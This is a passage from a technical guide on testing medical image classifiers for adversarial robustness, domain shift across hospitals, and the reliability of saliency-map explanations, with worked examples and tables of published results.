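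Their experiments on real images agree with the theory. An adversarially trained network fitted its CIFAR-10 training photographs almost perfectly even under attack. On new photographs, its clean accuracy was about 87%, but its robust accuracy was only 47%. With a collection of more than 600,000 house-number images, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

This makes adversarial training seem difficult for a rare disease with a few hundred positive images. The theorem is about small datasets, but a large dataset can still lack variety. A hundred thousand X-rays from one hospital might be enough to train a model to resist small perturbations on that hospital's images, yet provide no information about other scanners. In Taori and colleagues' experiments, training on fewer ImageNet photographs lowered accuracy without changing effective robustness. Some models trained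 on much larger and more varied collections had slightly higher effective robustness, though one trained on 300 million images did not.

Schmidt and colleagues' proof links attacks to a form of domain shift. The attacker can use one fixed perturbation for each class, so the same failure could occur without an attacker if the images changed in that way. But the change would have to move images of sick and healthy patients in opposite directions. A new scanner usually changes both groups in much the same way, so the proof has little bearing on ordinary scanner differences.

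### Would causal features protect against both?

Some researchers hope to solve both problems by making models rely only on signs that the disease causes. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 82 studies of this approach. Pneumonia causes fluid in the lungs at every hospital, while the link between pneumonia and portable X-ray machines depends on how each hospital works. A model that used only the fluid should therefore work anywhere. One method in the review, invariant risk minimisation, trains a model on data from several hospitals and favours features whose relationship with the diagnosis is the same at all of them.

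Abdelsamea and colleagues go further and claim that this approach is a "unified defence mechanism" against domain shift and attacks, because relying on features that the disease doesn't cause makes a model vulnerable to both. Where they make this claim, they report no test of a medical model under attack and rely mainly on general arguments and work on cybersecurity. In their introduction, they acknowledge that it is largely unverified whether current networks learn causal features rather than correlations that happen to be stable.

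Relying on causal signs plausibly protects a network against domain shift, but the case that it protects against attacks is much weaker. A faint tissue texture could be a real effect of the disease, occur at every hospital and still be easy to reverse with a change of two grey levels. Invariant risk minimisation gives no reason to reject it. The network also has to detect causal signs from pixels, and an attacker can interfere with that step. In Nakkiran's task, the only useful sign was whether the image was black or white, and the network was still easy to fool.

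Even under domain shift, causal features can't solve every problem, because a model can recognise the right signs of pneumonia and still disagree with the local labels if hospitals define the disease differently, as Mount Sinai and the other hospitals in Zech and colleagues' study did. A fair test of the claim would be to train the same network with and without a causal method on images from several hospitals, then evaluate both versions on images from another hospital and under AutoAttack.

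### Comparing the tests on one model

Developers can check for a common cause in their own model by reducing one weakness and measuring the effect on the other. They would train four versions: one in the ordinary way, one with adversarial training, one on realistic corruptions, and one with both adversarial training and corruptions. They should train each version with several random seeds, because D'Amour and colleagues showed that seeds alone can change how a model behaves on unfamiliar images. They would then test every version on unaltered images, attacked images, images with each type of corruption, and images from a hospital that supplied no training images. If adversarial training improves accuracy at that hospital over the ordinary version, the two weaknesses probably overlap in this model. If it improves only accuracy under attack, they are probably separate.

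They could also train a network only on nonrobust features, as Mouton and colleagues did, and test it at the other hospital. If it performs as well there as at the training hospital, the nonrobust features are predictive at both, and removing them might lower accuracy at both.

A hospital that has bought a finished model can't retrain it, but it can compare the test results. In the table below, a model "passes" a test if it performs nearly as well as it does on unaltered images from the training hospital, with the decision threshold fixed. The attack should be at least as strong as AutoAttack, with a budget that suits the threat model. Several causes can produce the same pattern, so each explanation is only the most likely starting point.

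| Small attacks | Realistic corruptions | New hospital | What the pattern suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Passes | No weakness within the range of the tests | Whether the attack works at a very large budget; more hospitals |
| Fails | Passes | Passes | Nonrobust features that carry over between hospitals, or quirks of this one model | Whether the perturbations also fool separately trained models; whether anyone could carry out the attack |
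| Passes | Fails | Passes | Sensitivity to changes larger than the attack budget, such as contrast | Which corruptions cause the failure and how often they occur in use |
| Passes | Passes | Fails | A visible shortcut, different patients or different labelling | Have the same radiologists relabel images from both hospitals; look for markers, tubes and other shortcuts |
| Fails | Fails | Passes | Reliance on faint patterns that the new hospital's images preserve | Results for each corruption; older scanners and poor-quality images |
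| Fails | Passes | Fails | Probably two separate problems | Investigate the hospital's patients, labels and shortcuts separately from the attack |
| Passes | Fails | Fails | Differences in image quality or processing between the hospitals | Whether the new hospital's images resemble the corruptions that cause failures |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | A common cause is possible, but several separate ones could look the same | Whether adversarial training improves all three results or only the first |

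## Checking what the model relies on and whether its explanations hold

A model that withstands attacks and corruptions but fails at a new hospital may be relying on a shortcut, which the tester has to identify. Developers often supply saliency maps that seem to show it. Different methods of making these maps can mark different parts of the same X-ray, so the tester first needs to know how the software calculated the map.

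### What gradient saliency and Grad-CAM calculate

Gradient saliency uses nearly the same calculation as FGSM. If S is the model's score for a disease, before conversion to a probability, the map's value at pixel i is:

M(i) = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

A pixel's brightness shows how much a very slight change to it would alter the score, not how much the pixel contributed to the score. In the linear toy model, every weight has the same size, so the map is the same flat grey for every patient, whether the model gives them a 5% or a 95% probability of disease. The map also doesn't distinguish pixels that support the diagnosis from pixels that count against it, as *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* points out.

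Grad-CAM works near the end of the network. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids, each of which responds to one learned pattern. If Aₖ(i, j) is the value of grid k at row i and column j, the calculation is:

wₖ = average of ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) over all positions

M(i, j) = max(0, sum over k of wₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose there are only two grids. The first has a value of 3 at the top of the lung and 0 at the bottom, with an average gradient of 0.5. The second has a value of 2 in both places, with an average gradient of −0.4. The map's value at the top is (3 × 0.5) + (2 × −0.4) = 0.7. At the bottom, the sum is (0 × 0.5) + (2 × −0.4) = −0.8, which becomes 0.

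A bright area on a Grad-CAM map means that the image has patterns near that spot that tend to raise the model's score for the disease. The map doesn't identify the patterns, and it leaves out evidence against the disease. It is also coarse. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) describes 14 by 14 grids stretched over images of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. On an X-ray 35 cm across, each cell covers 2.5 cm, which is wider than many lung nodules.

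Most of the other common methods are variations on these two:

- SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank baseline image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images.
- XRAI adds up integrated gradients over whole regions.
- Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network.
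- Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

### Two separate questions

A map can misrepresent the model, which can itself be wrong about the disease. Saporta and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models, a good one that uses the relevant part of the image and a bad one that uses a shortcut. In either case, the map may or may not reflect the model.

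| | The map reflects the model | The map doesn't reflect the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses signs of disease | The map marks the lesion | The map may mark something else, so the tester rejects a good model |
| The model uses a shortcut | The map marks the shortcut | The map may mark the lesion by chance, so the tester accepts a bad model |

If a map misses the lesion, the tester can't tell from the map alone whether the model or the map is wrong. Saporta and colleagues call rejecting a good model the nightmare scenario, but accepting a bad one is probably worse for patients. The tester therefore has to check that the map reflects what the model relies on before using it to judge the model.

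### Randomising the weights

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They first replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the first layer, and compared the map after each stage with the original. They then trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network did no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

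Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. In the first test, their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without training. An X-ray has clear edges around the ribs, heart and lungs, so such a map could look anatomically sensible whatever the model had learned.

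After randomisation, the integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph, but whether each pixel counted for or against the answer was now unrelated to the original map. Someone comparing the two maps by eye could easily miss this change.

The test can be misleading when a photograph contains only one object, because a trained network and a random one may both produce a map that marks that object when nothing else is there. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and gradient saliency both passed on these images. Passing or failing therefore depends partly on the images, and a result from everyday photographs may not hold for X-rays.

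A tester can adapt this idea by building a task with a known answer. For example, they could add a small grey square to half of a set of X-rays and train a network to detect the square. An explanation method whose maps don't mark the square is unlikely to be reliable for a subtler sign.

### Comparing maps with what radiologists mark

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods on two collections of chest X-rays. The first had 10,675 images, some with outlines of collapsed lungs, and the second had 14,863, some with boxes around pneumonia. The test sets contained 246 and 601 positive cases, respectively. They trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 to detect each condition, starting from ImageNet weights.

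They measured overlap pixel by pixel. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels inside the radiologists' mark, and recall is the share of the mark that the map highlights. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) combines the two over all thresholds, and 1 is perfect. As a low baseline, they averaged all the marks in the training and validation sets into a single image and used it for every patient. As a high baseline, they trained separate networks to locate the disease directly.

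| | Collapsed lung, AUPRC | Pneumonia, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Best map (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| The same average picture for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Worst map (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

XRAI was the only method that clearly beat the average picture, which does not depend on the patient's X-ray. For pneumonia, two of the methods overlapped the boxes better when the network had random weights than when it was trained. Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained to locate the disease when its location is needed. This is sensible, but it requires X-rays marked by hand.

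Overlap with the lesion is a poor measure of whether a map reflects the model. For example, Arun and colleagues point out that a chest tube lies mostly outside the outlined area. If the model uses the tube as a shortcut, an accurate map will mark the tube and score badly.

Saporta and colleagues compared how well seven saliency methods and radiologists locate findings on X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten findings on images from CheXpert, a large public collection, and other radiologists marked the same images independently. The researchers measured how well the saliency maps and the second group's marks matched the first two radiologists' outlines. They counted only images on which the model had found the disease, so that a wrong diagnosis wouldn't lower a map's score.

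They used two measures. The first, intersection over union, is the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. The second, hit rate, only requires the map's brightest point to fall inside the outline. The two can give very different results. On one X-ray with fluid around the lung, the map's intersection over union was only 0.078, but its brightest point was inside the outline.

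Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best of the combinations tested, but its average overlap was about a quarter lower than the radiologists'. Its hit rate was 29.4% lower overall and 65.9% lower for lung lesions. Grad-CAM did worst on small and irregular findings, as one would expect from a 14 by 14 grid. It overlapped better than the second group of radiologists on two findings, consolidation and atelectasis (collapsed areas of lung tissue).

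The model detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. Devices are plainly visible, and a model this accurate probably detects the device itself, so the map is more likely to be wrong than the model. A tester who relied on the map could have rejected the model for no good reason.

Saporta and colleagues also found that maps overlapped better when the model was more confident, and suggested that the maps may be safer to use in those cases. But the correlation across all ten findings was weak (0.285), and an attack can leave a model fully confident in a wrong answer.

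In three-dimensional scans, a map also has to mark the right slice. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, which presents a competing method, reports a radiologist's ratings of 150 Grad-CAM maps from a 3D ResNet. The radiologist did not know which method had produced each map. Only 37 maps marked the slice with the lesion, and none marked the core of the lesion. The ratings come from one radiologist, and the competing method's developers stood to benefit from a weak comparison, but zero in 150 leaves little doubt that these maps locate lesions poorly.

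### Repeating the training

Two networks that do equally well on the same task can produce different saliency maps, though a doctor might expect the maps to agree. Arun and colleagues trained Inception-v3 twice and compared the maps from the two runs by structural similarity (SSIM), then compared Inception-v3's maps with DenseNet-121's. For collapsed lung, XRAI's maps had a similarity of 0.643 between the two training runs, and SmoothGrad's only 0.176. XRAI's similarity dropped to 0.487 between the two architectures.

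The next table combines these results with the overlap test and a version of the randomisation test. In each cell, the first answer is for collapsed lung and the second for pneumonia. The researchers counted maps as similar if their SSIM was above 0.5.

| Method | Overlaps disease better than the average picture | Changes enough when weights are random | Similar after retraining | Similar in another architecture |
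|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | No / No | No / Yes | No / No | No / No |
| SmoothGrad | No / No | No / Yes | No / No | No / No |
| Integrated gradients | No / No | No / No | No / No | No / No |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | No / No | No / Yes | No / No | No / No |
| Grad-CAM | No / No | Yes / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes |
| XRAI | Yes / Yes | No / No | Yes / Yes | No / Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | No / No | Yes / Yes | No / Yes | No / No |
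| Guided Grad-CAM | No / No | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | No / Yes |

No method passed every test. XRAI's maps overlapped the disease best and were the most repeatable, but they changed too little when the network's weights were random. A map could be stable between training runs because it mostly follows the image, which is the same each time. XRAI's maps still depend partly on the model, since they overlapped the disease better for trained networks than for random ones.

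Guided backpropagation passed the randomisation test in Arun and colleagues' study but failed it in 2018, although Adebayo worked on both studies. Arun and colleagues' pass mark may explain the difference. They required a map from the randomised network to differ from the original at least as much as maps of two different patients differ from each other. Chest X-rays look much alike, so if a method's maps mostly trace the ribs and heart, maps of different patients will also be similar, which makes the test easy to pass. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024) reached the conclusion in its title after assessing maps for arm X-rays against four criteria.

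Poor repeatability is also hard to interpret. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks trained in the same way can behave differently on unfamiliar images, so two networks may rely on different patterns. If they do, accurate maps of them should differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations need not match. For a hospital, this means that the results of checking a map on one version of a model may not apply to the next.

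### Removing what the map marks

A more direct test is to erase the marked pixels from the image and see whether the model's score changes. Suppose a model gives an X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.90. If erasing the 10% of pixels that are brightest on the map lowers the score to 0.40, while erasing a random 10% lowers it only to 0.85, the map marks pixels that the model relies on. If both lower it to 0.85, the map is no better than chance for this patient.

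*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, warns that the result depends on how the tester removes the pixels. Blacking out part of a chest X-ray, for example, could make it look like a collapsed lung, and the model would then be responding to the blacked-out area. Filling the gap with plausible tissue partly avoids this problem. For vision transformers, the case study recommends masking attention so that the network ignores the chosen squares, which it says is not yet common in medical imaging.

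The size of the erased regions and the score the tester tracks also matter. If a model calls a sick patient healthy, the tester could track its confidence in "healthy", the answer it gave, or in "sick", the correct answer. With two classes, lowering one raises the other. To learn why the model made the mistake, the tester should track its confidence in "healthy". A vendor's report should state all of these choices, because they could affect which map looks best.

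### How an attack can break an explanation

A small perturbation can change the map and leave the diagnosis alone, or change the diagnosis and leave a map that still looks plausible. Adebayo and colleagues cite two early attacks on saliency maps, by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Kindermans and colleagues. For an attack on the map alone, the attacker solves a problem much like the one for an ordinary attack:

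maximise D(M(x + δ), M(x)), with the same diagnosis and |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here M(x) is the map for image x, and D measures how much two maps differ. To see why this can work, suppose a simple model's score is the larger of two numbers, one computed from the upper lungs and one from the lower lungs. For one patient, these numbers are 2.00 and 1.99. The gradient map marks only the upper lungs, because a tiny change in the lower lungs wouldn't affect the score. A perturbation that raises the second number by 0.02 moves the whole map to the lower lungs but raises the score only to 2.01.

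A fragile map can be accurate without being very useful. Both maps correctly describe what a tiny change would do, but neither shows that the patient has almost equal evidence in both places, which a doctor would want to know.

The linear toy model shows the opposite failure. FGSM reversed one patient's diagnosis, but the gradients of a linear model are the same for every image, so the map didn't change at all. Against a real network, an attacker can aim for this result by rewarding a wrong diagnosis and penalising any change in the map:

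maximise L(f(x + δ), y) − λ × D(M(x + δ), M(x))

Here λ (lambda) sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping the map the same, and the other symbols are as before.

In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (2024), Zhang, Chao and colleagues tested seven saliency methods on 191,229 chest X-rays and 7,022 brain MRI images. They measured how closely changes in the saliency map followed changes in the model's prediction, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect match. On the chest X-rays, the highest value for any method was 0.25 in the sensitivity test and 0.12 in the robustness test. Most of the team had already written about the problem in a conference paper, *Overlooked Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps* (2022).

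They also attacked a research prototype from a commercial vendor without knowing its internal details. Its AUC fell by 8.6% while its saliency maps stayed the same. The drop is modest compared with those from the white-box attacks on Ma and colleagues' models, but a radiologist who checked the maps would not have seen any sign of it. The perturbed images were also hard to spot by eye. Two radiologists looked at 270 pairs of X-rays and identified them correctly less than 44.8% of the time.

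Ma and colleagues, by contrast, found that attacking their medical models moved the Grad-CAM heatmap from the lesion to regions unrelated to the diagnosis. In everyday photographs the heatmap moved less, for example from a cat's ear to its face. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (2021) shows a similar change in the gradient map of a melanoma. Both papers illustrate the effect with selected images, so they don't show how often it happens.

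Part of the movement in these maps may come from how researchers draw them. If a map explains whichever answer the model gives, an attack that changes the answer from "melanoma" to "benign" also changes which score the map explains, and evidence for "benign" has no obvious location. It would be fairer to compare the maps for "melanoma" before and after the attack.

Using a misplaced map as an alarm might catch an attacker who considered only the diagnosis, as Ma and colleagues did. But an adaptive attacker who knows about the alarm can target the map as well, and the vendor's prototype shows that a diagnosis can change without the map changing. The tester should therefore run both kinds of attack and compare the results with those from shuffled noise of the same size, as in a transfer test. If shuffled noise moves the map as far as the attack does, the map is too unstable to use even without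 an attacker.

### Using maps and outside images to find shortcuts

Maps can still suggest what to investigate. Suppose that many of a pneumonia model's maps mark the metal marker in the corner of the X-ray. The tester can then check the suspicion without relying on the map:

1. Cover the marker on X-rays with and without pneumonia, and record how the scores change.
2. Paste the same marker onto X-rays that lack it. On other copies, paste a patch of the same size from elsewhere in the image as a control.
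3. Test the model at a hospital where the marker has no connection with pneumonia.

If pasting the marker onto healthy patients' images raises their average score from 0.2 to 0.5 and the control patch leaves it at 0.2, the marker affects the diagnosis. A drop in accuracy at the other hospital would then suggest that the model depends on the marker. Neither the drop alone nor the maps alone would be enough, because the drop could have another cause and the maps don't show whether the marker mattered to patients.

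Whether saliency maps agree with medical criteria can also depend on where the images come from. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* examined networks that detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. On glaucoma images from the researchers' own collection, most maps marked the upper and lower parts of the optic disc, consistent with medical criteria. On images from other sources, the networks were less accurate and the maps no longer matched those criteria, even where accuracy fell only slightly.

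One explanation is that the networks had never relied firmly on those parts of the disc. Another is that the saliency methods worked less well on unfamiliar images, since, according to the study, gradient-based maps can understate a region's importance once a model's output is saturated. Repeating the removal test on the outside images would help distinguish these explanations. A vendor's gallery of convincing maps from the training hospital can't show which is right.

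Some shortcuts have no particular location in the image. Zech and colleagues found a hospital signature in most parts of an X-ray, so a pneumonia model that used it might produce a map spread across the lungs, where a doctor would expect it. Arun and colleagues mention similar clues, including small lung volumes and the look of a portable X-ray, which suggest that the patient is in hospital. To find such a shortcut, the tester has to compare results between hospitals and machines, or train a network to recognise an image's source, as Zech and colleagues did.

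### What a map can't show about a lesion

Even a perfect map shows only which part of the image the model relies on. If it marks a tumour, the model may be using the tumour's shape, its brightness or a faint texture inside it that no human can perceive. Radiologists who see the overlay will probably assume that the model used the same features they did. Mouton and colleagues note that people generally can't interpret nonrobust features. Such features could occur inside a lesion.

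A tester can check which features of a lesion the model relies on by changing the lesion in controlled ways. A slight blur removes fine texture but leaves the shape, so a large drop in the score would suggest that the model relies on the texture. The tester can also limit an attack to the pixels inside the lesion. If changing them by one grey level reverses the diagnosis but a radiologist sees no difference, the model is using something in the lesion that the radiologist isn't. As a control, the tester can apply the same blur and attack to healthy tissue nearby.

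Maps for healthy patients are also difficult to check. The evidence for "no pneumonia" is the absence of signs anywhere in the lungs, which leaves a map no correct place to mark. Radiologists' outlines exist only for disease, so the overlap tests can't check these maps. This is a serious gap for a triage tool, because the most harmful mistake is to send a sick patient to the back of the queue, and the map for that patient would explain an answer of "no finding".

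### Is a tidier map a sign of better reasoning?

Gradient maps of ordinary networks often look like random speckles, and adversarial training can make them neater. Mouton and colleagues show gradient maps for one CT slice of a right kidney, from an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one. The adversarially trained network's map concentrates on relevant anatomy and hardly changes when they attack the image. The ordinary network's map looks almost like noise and changes markedly under attack.

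Adversarial training should improve the gradient map because it makes the network less sensitive to tiny perturbations. This reduces the gradients for faint patterns, so larger structures stand out. The clearer map therefore reflects a real change in the network.

However, the kidney example exaggerates the difference in stability, because each map explains the class the network predicted. The attack fooled the ordinary network, so its two maps explain different classes, while the other network's two maps explain the same class. The example is also a single small image, and the task was to name an organ, which is easier to find than a faint sign of disease.

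A tidy map doesn't show that the model uses signs of disease. A metal marker is large and distinct, so a network that withstands small perturbations could rely on it and produce a very neat map of it. A speckled map could accurately show that an ordinary network depends on faint patterns all over the image. That network might be worth replacing even though its map is accurate. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images in Mouton and colleagues' experiments, so a hospital that uses it might get neater maps but more mistakes.

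Other methods make a map cleaner without changing the model. SmoothGrad averages away some of the speckle, but its maps had the lowest similarity between training runs in both of Arun and colleagues' datasets. Guided backpropagation gives sharp outlines, but in the 2018 tests it gave the same outlines for networks with random weights. Asking radiologists which map they prefer would therefore measure how readable the maps are. To test whether adversarial training improves a model's reasoning, researchers should plant a known shortcut in the training data and check whether the adversarially trained network uses it less than the ordinary one.

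### Explanations in concepts and words

Some models explain their predictions with scores for concepts, such as "fluid at the base of the lung: 0.8", instead of a coloured overlay. Arun and colleagues mention networks that first output measurements such as shape and texture, and cite computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that high-stakes decisions need models whose reasoning people can follow from the start. If the final diagnosis depends only on the listed concepts, people don't have to guess which ones the model combined.

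To check that the model uses its concept score for fluid, the tester can change the score by hand and see whether the diagnosis follows. To check that the score represents fluid, the tester needs images on which radiologists have marked it. A network might instead learn to predict "fluid" from the look of a portable X-ray, and this shortcut would then appear in the explanation as "fluid".

Vision-language models can explain a diagnosis in full sentences. A paragraph about a shadow in the left lung may describe what the model used, or it may only be the kind of text that usually accompanies that diagnosis. To check, a tester can remove the shadow, or mirror the image so that the shadow appears on the right, and compare the new explanation and diagnosis with the originals. If the text still describes a shadow on the left, it isn't based on the edited image. If removing the shadow changes the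 text correctly but leaves the diagnosis the same, the shadow probably wasn't the reason for the diagnosis.

Written explanations also need to be tested under attack, since an attacker can aim for answers that are wrong but believable, as in *When Background Matters*. A doctor who reads a believable explanation of a wrong diagnosis may be less likely to question it than one who sees only a number. The tester should therefore show doctors some of these answers with the images and count how many mistakes they catch.

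## Adapting a model to a new hospital without losing robustness

Once a tester has traced a model's failure at a new hospital to a cause such as a different scanner, developers can often correct the failure by adapting the model. Most adaptation methods aim only to raise accuracy on unaltered images, so a model can perform much better at the new hospital and still be just as easy to attack. Some methods also change the model while it is in use, which gives an attacker another way to tamper with it.

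### The options and the data they need

| Method | Images needed from the new hospital | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Image or stain normalisation | A few, without labels | The image, before it reaches the model |
| Fine-tuning | Labelled images | The model's parameters |
| Feature alignment | Many, without labels, plus the original labelled training images | The model's parameters |
| Self-training | Many, without labels | The model's parameters |
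| Test-time adaptation | Only the images awaiting a diagnosis | Part of the model or the image, during use |
| Domain generalisation | None | The original training |

Image normalisation makes the new hospital's images resemble the old ones. Suppose pixel values average 120 at the old hospital, with a standard deviation of 40, and 140 at the new one, with a standard deviation of 30. A pixel of 170 at the new hospital is one standard deviation above average, so the software changes it to 160, which is one standard deviation above the old hospital's average. Stain normalisation similarly matches the dye colours in tissue images to those of a reference slide. Neither method can correct for differences in patients or labelling.

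Normalisation can also enlarge an attack. The software in this example stretches the contrast by a third, so a change of one grey level in the hospital's file becomes 1.33 levels at the model's input. The tester should therefore perturb the file before normalising it.

Fine-tuning continues the model's training on labelled images from the new hospital. A few images may be enough, as with the soft-tissue tumour models that recovered much of their accuracy from a small number of local slides. But ordinary fine-tuning includes no attacked images, so it does nothing to preserve the resistance that a model gained from adversarial training.

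In self-training, the model labels the new hospital's unlabeled images, and the developers continue training it on its most confident predictions, called "pseudo-labels". If 60 of 600 pseudo-labels are wrong, the model trains on a set with 10% wrong labels and may become more confident in the same mistakes.

Domain generalisation usually means training the model on images from several hospitals or varying the appearance of the training images. Invariant risk minimisation, the causal method that Abdelsamea and colleagues reviewed, is a domain generalisation method.

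### Hiding the hospital from the model

The goal of feature alignment is to make the network's features the same for both hospitals, so that a classifier trained on the old hospital's labels also works at the new one. *Exploring Adversarially Robust Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lo and Patel, 2022) describes a widely used version, DANN, which has three parts. A feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers. A classifier learns to predict the diagnosis from those numbers, using the old hospital's labels. A third network, the discriminator, predicts from the same numbers which hospital the image came from.

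The discriminator learns to identify an image's hospital from its features, while the feature extractor learns to produce features that make it fail. If the discriminator is right only half the time on equal numbers of images from each hospital, it can no longer use the features to tell the hospitals apart.

This is domain-adversarial training, and "adversarial" refers to the contest between the two networks. The model never sees an attacked image during training, so a vendor who advertises domain-adversarial training has given no evidence that the model can withstand an attack.

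### What the Ben-David bound promises

The theoretical case for alignment comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Their result for a model with two possible answers is:

error at new hospital ≤ error at old hospital + ½ × divergence + joint error

The joint error is the lowest sum of errors at the two hospitals that any single model of the same type could achieve. Two models of that type may disagree more often at one hospital than at the other. The divergence is twice the largest possible gap between a pair's disagreement rates at the two hospitals, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

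Suppose the pair with the largest gap disagrees on 4% of images at the old hospital and 14% at the new one, so half the divergence is 10 percentage points. If the model's error at the old hospital is 8% and the joint error is 3%, its error at the new hospital is at most 8% + 10% + 3% = 21%.

The proof compares the model with the ideal one that achieves the joint error. At the new hospital, the model can be wrong only where the ideal model is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate there exceeds the rate at the old hospital by at most half the divergence. At the old hospital, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these errors and half the divergence gives the bound.

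The bound is often useless for unadapted images. Zech and colleagues' network distinguished NIH X-rays from Mount Sinai X-rays almost perfectly. If the model family includes such a network and one that always gives the same answer, half the divergence is about 0.999, so the bound only guarantees an error below about 100%. Alignment is meant to reduce the divergence by removing differences between the hospitals from the features.

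Alignment can also increase the joint error, which developers can't measure without labels from the new hospital. In Zech and colleagues' data, 1.2% of NIH X-rays and 34.2% of Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label. If alignment makes the features' distribution identical at both hospitals, any classifier that uses them must flag the same share of patients at each, so its error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 33 percentage points. The discriminator can no longer tell the hospitals apart, as intended, but the features have lost information about the disease.

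The bound applies to images as they arrive from the hospital, not to images altered by an attacker, so a model can fail on attacked images even when every term in the bound is zero. In the linear toy model from the section on worst-case attacks, FGSM could move the sum by 1.97 with a budget of one grey level. Suppose two hospitals have identical images, and the sum is 1.5 for every sick patient and −1.5 for every healthy one. The model makes no errors at the old hospital, and the divergence and joint error are zero, so the bound correctly gives an error of zero at the new hospital. But FGSM moves 1.5 to −0.47 and −1.5 to 0.47, so the model misclassifies every attacked image.

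Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues (2024), in *DART*, proved a separate bound for attacked images. The bound adds the ordinary error at the old hospital, an allowance for the limited number of images, and a worst-case term. The worst-case term is the largest sum of the divergence and twice the joint error that an attacker could produce by perturbing the new hospital's images. Aligning unaltered images can leave this term large. It also depends partly on the missing labels, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the joint error is often larger for attacked images.

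Their training method, also called DART, is designed to reduce all three main terms. In white-box tests on 46 pairs of domains, it had higher average robust accuracy than earlier methods on all four collections. The largest relative gain for one pair was 29.2%, which would raise a robust accuracy of 40% to about 52%. The domains were digits, drawings, photographs and rendered objects, with no medical images.

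### Adversarial training without labels

Adversarial training normally needs the correct label for two steps. The attack uses it to find a perturbation that raises the loss, and the training step uses it as the answer the model should learn. Unlabelled images from the new hospital therefore can't be used for either step in the usual way.

Adversarial training on the old hospital's labelled images may not protect the model well at the new one. *Robustified Domain Adaptation* (2020) reports that such protection transfers poorly between domains. Lo and Patel compared this approach with two alternatives on VisDA-2017, where a model learns from labelled synthetic images of objects and has to recognise real ones. They attacked the models using white-box FGSM with a budget of 3, presumably grey levels.

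| Training, all with DANN | Unaltered | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 73.2% | 21.2% |
| Adversarial training on labelled synthetic images | 62.9% | 27.1% |
| Adversarial training on real images with pseudo-labels | 33.1% | 27.1% |
| Self-supervised adversarial training on real images | 67.1% | 35.0% |
| ARTUDA, the final method | 69.0% | 41.4% |

Pseudo-labels did badly. Lo and Patel blame errors in the labels, which came from an ordinary DANN model that is wrong on about 27% of the real images. Nakkiran's experiment shows that fitting wrong labels can also make a network easy to attack. But Wang and colleagues report promising results from a later method that uses pseudo-labels, so the failure may partly reflect how Lo and Patel implemented the idea.

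Self-supervised adversarial training avoids labels by using the model's output on the unaltered image as the reference:

maximise D(f(x + δ), f(x)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here D measures how much the two outputs differ, and training reduces that difference. This makes the model more consistent, but not necessarily more correct. If it classifies a sick patient as healthy, it learns to give the same wrong answer under attack. ARTUDA therefore also aligns both the unaltered and the attacked real images with the synthetic ones, which improves the outputs used as references.

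ARTUDA is robust to some degree, but how much depends partly on the attack. In the main tests, its accuracy was 44.3% under three steps of PGD. This fell to 40.7% with 20 steps, and to 27.3% under an attack that multiplies pixel values instead of adding to them. The reported attacks did not include AutoAttack, which might lower accuracy further.

Awais, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, transferred robustness from networks that others had already trained to resist attacks on ImageNet. They used these networks either as starting weights or as "teachers". If a teacher's features for two images in a batch are similar, training encourages the new model to treat those images as similar too. This needs no labels and no new attacked images. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy under 20-step PGD, again on VisDA-2017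 with a budget of 3.

| Adaptation | Ordinary starting weights | Robust starting weights | Robust teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1% / 0% | 25.7% / 6.6% | 44.7% / 11.1% |
| DANN | 71.3% / 0% | 65.8% / 38.2% | 65.3% / 34.1% |
| CDAN, a later version of DANN | 74.2% / 0% | 68.0% / 41.7% | 72.0% / 43.5% |

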